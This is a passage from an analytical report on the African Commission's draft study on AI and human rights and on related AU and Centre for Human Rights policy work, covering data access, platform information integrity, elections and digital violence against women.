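The drafters want a treaty, but they propose that the African Commission work towards it in stages. The Commission would first issue two declarations, one on civilian and one on military uses of AI, and then write a model law for national parliaments. The last stage would be an African framework convention on AI and human rights, a treaty that sets out general principles and leaves the detail to later protocols. Governments took this approach to climate change, agreeing a framework convention in 1992 and adding the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement later. The drafters think this format suits a technology that is changing quickly.

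The draft study also recommends a working group and a special rapporteur on AI. The African Commission's existing rapporteurs and working groups would examine how AI affects their own subjects.

The draft study recommends that states base AI policy on the Charter, assess AI's effects on human rights and measure how ready their institutions are for it. States should also train officials and set up independent regulators with power to monitor systems, enforce standards and deal with complaints. The study recommends that developers, including companies, carry out human rights impact assessments before they build and release a system, design for local languages and users with little digital experience, and give people a way to complain and obtain a remedy. Research institutions should train AI researchers in human rights and work with human rights practitioners.

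The regulator would probably matter most to people harmed by an AI system, because a company can ignore its own complaints procedure. But the drafters do not say which systems are risky enough to need an assessment, or how a poor country should pay for a regulator with the necessary technical staff.

ICNL's most serious criticism is that the findings do not support the recommendations. The drafters offer the Council of Europe's convention on AI as a model without analysing whether it would work in Africa, and earlier describe it as still under development. They also call existing African law insufficient without examining closely where it fails. ICNL asks whether the answer is to amend current laws, enforce them better or write new ones. This matters because a new treaty would achieve little in a country that does not enforce its existing data protection law.

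ICNL also wants recommendations that the African Commission can carry out itself, and the Commission cannot create the proposed treaty on its own. The drafters addressed the treaty proposal to the AU as well, so the objection is only partly fair. But they had set out to show how complaints and state reports could be used for AI, and the recommendations barely cover either. The African Commission could start asking governments about AI in the next state report it examines, without waiting for a declaration.

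ICNL also wants the study to say that states have a duty to involve the public in AI policy from the start. It points to Uganda, where civil society groups commented on the data protection bill and attended workshops. The drafters recommend collaboration with civil society, academics and companies, but the recommendation is so general that a government could claim to have met it by holding one conference.

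### Present status and other AU policies

The African Commission's communiqué of May 2025 does not list the study as adopted. The Commission extended the deadlines for three other studies at that session, but Resolution 473 had set no deadline for the AI study, so the lack of an extension reveals little about its progress. The study is also missing from the adopted documents in the *Final communiqué of the 84th Ordinary Session* (2025), the *Final communiqué of the 85th ordinary session* (2025) and the *Final Communiqué of the 86th Ordinary Session* (2026). Nor does it appear among those in the *Final Communiqué of the 39th Extraordinary Session* (2025) or the communiqués of the 87th and 88th ordinary sessions, the latter dated July 2026.

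AI came up again when the 89th session opened in Dakar on 12 October 2026. Senegal called for human rights to adapt to developments in AI, Ndongo (2026) reported in *Droits humains*. The session closed on 21 October, according to APAnews' *African Human Rights Commission Session ends in Dakar* (2026). It is unclear whether the commissioners adopted the study at the session.

The word "draft" does not appear on the study's title page or in its listing on AfricanLII, a free online library of African law. A lawyer who finds the study there could easily mistake it for the African Commission's settled position.

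Other AU bodies have made their own AI policy. The AU's Continental AI Strategy of 2024 is mainly a plan for using AI in development. The drafters do not discuss it in their section on AU law, which covers the AU's founding treaty and the human rights treaties. They rely heavily on a 2024 white paper from the AU's development agency, AUDA-NEPAD, to describe the benefits of AI. However, they reject the idea that "algorithmic fairness", which the white paper refers to, can satisfy the right to non-discrimination.

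They also suggest that the Peace and Security Council, the AU body responsible for preventing and managing conflicts, deal with the security risks of AI. The Council issued a communiqué on AI in April 2026. If the African Commission waits much longer, the AU's main policies on AI may be in place before the study has any formal standing.

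## The Centre's own AI research, teaching and later standards work

While the draft study has waited for adoption, people at the Centre have written about AI, and the Centre has held a course and several meetings on it. The African Commission has also begun work on other standards that deal partly with AI. The Centre belongs to the alliance that drafted one of them and is helping to organise consultation on another. Its only known contribution to a third is a statement of support.

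### Who designs AI for African lawyers

Michael Aboneka argues that Africans should help design AI as well as use it. He is a lawyer and doctoral candidate at the Centre, where he studies AI and freedom of expression and supports the digital rights unit, according to the Artists at Risk Connection's profile, *Michael Aboneka*. In February 2026 he presented a paper on African legal research to a conference of law schools in India. In March he presented another at the African Cyber Law Conference in Johannesburg, where it won the award for best academic paper presentation.

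Developers train most large language models, the systems behind chatbots, mainly on Western and English-language text, so the models perform poorly in languages such as Luganda and isiZulu. The Centre for Human Rights (2026) reported that African speakers at the Indian conference discussed this as "coded exclusion". A lawyer's research tool could misread a witness statement. A social media moderation system may remove lawful speech because it misinterprets a local metaphor, or miss a threat in a language it barely covers. The Centre's remedy is "linguistic sovereignty", meaning AI that can interpret indigenous languages and cultural nuances.

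Aboneka describes African participation as a right, but the Centre's summaries of his papers do not identify a legal basis for it. The Charter's right to development could be one. A company could satisfy a weak version of this right by paying isiZulu speakers for recordings, while a strong version would put Africans in charge of the design. The strong version is a long way off. Aboneka told the Johannesburg audience that more than 600 million people in Africa lack electricity, according to the Centre's *CHR's Michael Aboneka wins best academic paper presentation* (2026).

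African data would not remove every bias either. Participants in India pointed out that a system trained on past judgments may reproduce the inequalities in them, and an African tool trained on colonial-era case law could do the same. Uday Umesh Lalit, a former chief justice of India, wanted AI to summarise cases and find precedents, since Indian courts have a backlog of more than 55 million cases. Conference participants wanted humans to make the final ruling. But a tool that chooses which precedents a judge reads can also influence the ruling, so it matters who designs it.

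### Borrowing rules from Europe

Kakooza's master's dissertation at the University of Pretoria, *Governing artificial intelligence under the African human rights system* (2021), deals with who writes the rules for AI, whereas Aboneka's papers are about who builds it. Kakooza was quite willing to borrow rules from elsewhere. He found that the Charter and various soft law texts, including Resolution 473, already apply to AI, but he considered the protection minimal because most of these texts predate modern AI and were not written with automation in mind.

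Kakooza recommended that the African Commission and two AU bodies, one for communications technology and one for international law, learn from the European Union and the Council of Europe. He wanted them to adopt a risk-based approach, which puts the heaviest duties on the most dangerous uses of AI, and a precautionary one, which lets regulators act before they have full proof of harm. He also wanted thorough multidisciplinary research before any drafting, and legal standards for every stage of an algorithm's life.

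Participants at the 2026 Johannesburg conference warned against importing foreign regulatory models. They preferred rules based on local evidence and on African ideas such as ubuntu, custodianship and reciprocity.

The two positions are easier to combine than they look, because an African regulator can use the method of ranking systems by risk but rank them differently. A Ugandan regulator, for example, might put a medical chatbot that fails in Luganda near the top, though a European one has little reason to worry about it. The preparatory research that Kakooza recommended is the obvious way to find such risks. Reciprocity, however, must become a duty before anyone can enforce it. That duty might require a company that trains a model on a community's recordings to give that community free use of the model.

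Cost is a stronger objection to the European approach. Regulators have to check whether companies have classified their systems honestly, and many in Africa would struggle to hire the staff to do it. A short list of banned or licensed uses might therefore work better at first than a full system of risk classes.

### Newsrooms and elections

In May 2025, Hlengiwe Dube, who manages the Centre's digital rights unit, wrote a blog post on AI and journalism, *Spotlight Turns to AI's Role in Shaping the Future of Journalism*. In a longer statement for World Press Freedom Day, *Reporting in the Brave New World* (2025), the Centre argued that AI could help underfunded African newsrooms by transcribing interviews, translating articles and checking facts. But it warned that opaque algorithms now determine which news millions of people see, and that governments use facial recognition and other AI to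 track journalists, which frightens off their sources.

The Centre called for laws against AI surveillance of journalists, for openness about algorithmic decisions and for binding international rules. Its surveillance proposal goes further than the draft study published a month earlier, which recommended no specific limit on facial recognition. But a ban that covered only journalists would leave a gap, because the police could still find out who met a reporter by following everyone else through a city's cameras. The Centre also recommended a commercial transcription service without mentioning that a reporter who uploads a confidential interview gives the company a copy.

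An earlier article from the Centre, *Beyond the ballot* (Makgale, 2024), argued that the right to vote includes access to credible information, so AI-generated falsehoods can damage that right even when every ballot is counted correctly. Makgale also saw benefits in chatbots. My Election Buddy helped voters find newly assigned polling stations during Nigeria's 2023 elections, and South Africa's Thoko the Bot explained voting procedures.

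Makgale's main worry about such tools was that they would miss people without internet access. The worry is sound, but Makgale overstated how many South Africans this affects. Makgale gives 45.34 million internet users and about 26 million social media users, the latter 42.8 per cent of the population, and concludes that 58.2 per cent have no access to the internet or social media. On those figures, roughly a quarter of South Africans were offline. The others in the 58.2 per cent use the internet but not social media, and a chatbot on an ordinary website could reach them.

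The Centre has since continued this work, mostly with partners. In July 2024 it held a workshop in Windhoek on information and elections with southern Africa's electoral commissions. In November 2025 it ran two webinars with UNESCO on harmful online content, for 20 and 35 participants, as part of the Social Media 4 Peace project. On 17 September 2026 it was a partner in the launch of a UNESCO project study of how South Africa governs such content while protecting free expression. Before South Africa's 2026 local elections, the Centre convened a discussion with UNESCO on disinformation, xenophobic narratives and AI, according to the Centre's digital rights news page. The notices describe the subjects and guests, but not any later changes by electoral commissions or platforms.

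### Does AI need its own bill of rights?

On 15 July 2025 the Centre hosted a closed expert consultation in Pretoria on whether the world needs a new AI bill of human rights. Its partners were the University of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI and the African Observatory on Responsible AI, part of a research organisation called the Global Center on AI Governance. The international lawyer Yuval Shany moderated the consultation. A public seminar followed, with Shany, the philosopher Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem and the law professor Jake Okechukwu Effoduh on the panel.

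The Centre for Human Rights (2025) published the questions the experts discussed, but not their individual positions or whether they agreed. The experts considered whether existing law covers the main risks, whether human rights law can legitimately govern companies, and whether a treaty, a declaration or an interpretive statement would be the best form for any new instrument. They also asked whether competition law, private law or technical standards could address some of these risks instead.

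A new bill would help most where existing rights cover a harm only by inference. For instance, it could state explicitly that a person refused a benefit by an algorithm has the right to have a human reconsider the decision. It could also set out companies' duties to people, which older treaties mostly leave to governments.

However, a treaty takes years to negotiate, and a government that disregards the rights it has already accepted may disregard new ones too. A bill might even weaken existing law if companies argued that new rights were needed because the old ones had never applied to AI. An interpretive statement avoids much of this trouble. The African Commission could issue a non-binding general comment explaining how the Charter applies to AI, and no state would need to ratify it.

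The Centre had leaned towards binding rules two months earlier, in its press freedom statement. Its partner, the Global Center on AI Governance, also favours them. In its *Submission to the UN Call for Written Input*, the Global Center proposed firm limits based on human rights, preferably in a global treaty on AI. It conceded that this would be hard to achieve in the present political climate, and it preferred flexible frameworks to detailed rules for most other matters.

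A later report on Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa, *Advancing Tech Justice in Africa*, gives the sceptics some support. The Global Center on AI Governance arranged to launch it at the University of Pretoria on 30 March 2026 with the Centre and the funder Luminate. According to the Global Center's *Report Launch* (2026), more people are bringing strategic lawsuits over technology, but weak enforcement, poor ratification of existing treaties and limited access to remedies hold back results. A new bill of rights would face the same obstacles.

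### A course and a workshop

The Centre and the Global Center also offered an online course on AI and human rights in Africa from 27 to 31 October 2025. It cost 150 US dollars, with a few scholarships available, and had places for up to 25 people, including officials, activists, academics and company staff. To earn a certificate, participants had to attend every session and write reflection notes each evening.

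The brochure, *Artificial intelligence and human rights in Africa* (2025), advertises 15 sessions but lists 16 topics. They include democracy, disability, work, climate justice, national security, children and the role of business. Privacy has its own session, although the draft study has no separate section on it. Autonomous weapons are not a listed topic, though they might have come up under national security.

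The brochure names no teachers, and the Centre does not appear to have published a list of participants. The Centre's digital rights news page does not mention a 2026 course, but it did not list the 2025 one either. With 25 places, the course could matter if it reached people who draft laws or investigate complaints, but there is no public evidence of whether it did.

The Centre had already held a more specialised workshop, on technology in private security, on 5 September 2024 with the ICT4Peace Foundation and the International Code of Conduct Association, which oversees a code for security companies. Officials, security firms, NGOs and academics discussed how companies deploy new technologies and whether they respect human rights when they do. The subject deserves more attention than it usually gets, because a guarding company that installs facial recognition can track passers-by who never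 agreed to deal with it. The Centre did not mention any resulting rules in its notice about the meeting.

### Data access

In November 2024 the African Commission adopted Resolution 620, its *Resolution on Promoting and Harnessing Data Access* (2024). The resolution extends the right to information from documents to data, such as statistics, datasets and research findings. The Commission urges states to make data held by public bodies available by default, along with private data where there is an overriding public interest. Exceptions must follow human rights standards. AI comes up only briefly, in a reference to its "increasing use" and in a call to address bias in data and automated decisions. Dube (2025), in *Harnessing Data for Human Rights and Sustainable Development*, applied that call to hiring, policing and credit scoring, none of which the resolution mentions.

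The resolution asked the special rapporteur on freedom of expression, Topsy-Sonoo, to develop standards. Topsy-Sonoo worked with the African Alliance for Access to Data, a group of organisations that includes the Centre. The alliance had initiated the Accra Statement of October 2024, and Dube writes that the resolution builds on that statement. As with the Model Law a decade earlier, some of the same people helped to bring about a mandate and then to carry it out. Tlakula, the rapporteur behind the Model Law, represented South Africa's Information Regulator at a drafting workshop in Johannesburg in September 2025. Research ICT Africa's *Advancing the development of Data Access Guidelines through Resolution 620* (2025) records that workshop participants thought better data access could help Africans develop AI locally.

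After 15 months of work, the alliance gave its fourth draft in February 2026 to Topsy-Sonoo, who said she would use it to write her own version. Dube spoke at the alliance's discussion before the handover, according to Media Rights Agenda's *African Alliance on Data Access Presents Draft Guidelines to Special Rapporteur* (2026). The Centre therefore took part in the drafting through the alliance, but it is not known which passages, if any, came from the Centre's staff.

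The resulting draft would have states proactively publish data in reusable formats and adopt national rules on data governance. Topsy-Sonoo (2026) told the African Commission in her *Intersession Report* that the draft also stresses access to data held by online platforms for research in the public interest. This may be its most useful provision for AI, because outside researchers could use the data to test whether a platform's ranking system gives hateful posts a larger audience, which they can otherwise only guess at.

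The African Commission reviewed the guidelines at its session in February and March 2026 and invited comments until 14 July. MISA (2026) welcomed the draft but asked for published impact assessments before large data projects begin, clearer liability when third parties misuse data, and regular updates. It also asked for guidance on African datasets held outside the continent. The lack of such guidance is a serious gap for local AI developers, because a rule giving access to a ministry's files does not help them get data stored in another country.

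### Information integrity and technology companies

The African Commission adopted Resolution 630, its *Resolution on developing Guidelines to assist States monitor technology companies*, in March 2025. The Commission was alarmed that technology companies were retreating from earlier commitments on information integrity, and it rejected "community notes", corrections written by a platform's users, as a substitute for independent fact-checking. It also complained about the "weaponisation" of an unnamed social network and its AI services.

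AI is much more central to these guidelines than to the resolution on data access. The African Commission wants companies to train their moderation systems in African languages and employ enough people to assess content and handle appeals. This is a more practical form of the human control it asked for in Resolution 473, because it puts people where mistakes can be corrected. The Commission also wants companies to publish human rights impact assessments before risky changes, especially around elections, health crises and possible violence. The guidelines are meant to help governments monitor how well platforms perform.

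That last part could let governments that already restrict platforms present censorship as monitoring. In February 2026, Topsy-Sonoo wrote to Gabon about reports that the authorities had blocked Facebook, WhatsApp, TikTok, Instagram and YouTube to stop false information. The guidelines will need to separate checking a company's procedures, such as its response times and language coverage, from ordering it to remove particular posts. An independent regulator would be a safer choice than a ministry to do the monitoring.

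The Centre did not lead this project. CIPESA's *Consultations Launched for African Guidelines on Ensuring Information Integrity on Tech Platforms* (2025) describes how Media Monitoring Africa, a South African group now called Moxii Africa, launched the consultations with UNESCO. The Centre for Human Rights (2025) welcomed the resolution and a companion text on public interest content, and said it was ready to contribute. It has worked with Moxii on elections and was a partner in its October 2026 media festival, so it may have advised informally, but no source credits it with drafting or convening.

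The organisers had hoped to launch the guidelines on World Press Freedom Day in May 2026, but Topsy-Sonoo was still asking for contributions that month. In July the African Commission reviewed a draft, now titled "Guidelines on Information Integrity and the Responsibilities of Technology Companies Operating in Africa", but did not list it as adopted. It is unclear whether the commissioners adopted this text or the data access guidelines at their October session in Dakar.

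### Digital violence against women

The Centre has a more active part in the African Commission's study of digital violence against women. The Commission extended the deadline for the study in July 2026. In an invitation that seems to date from late 2026, the Centre, the Commission and Equality Now, a women's rights organisation, invited people to an online consultation on the draft. The invitation shows that the Centre is a partner and convenor, but not who wrote the draft.

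The study's recommendations could lead to guidelines or new national laws. The Centre's short notice does not mention AI, but the most likely connection is sexually explicit deepfakes, which anyone can now make from a few ordinary photographs. If the AI study leaves out such images, despite ICNL's request, this study could recommend that platforms remove them quickly and that the law allow victims to sue the people who make them.
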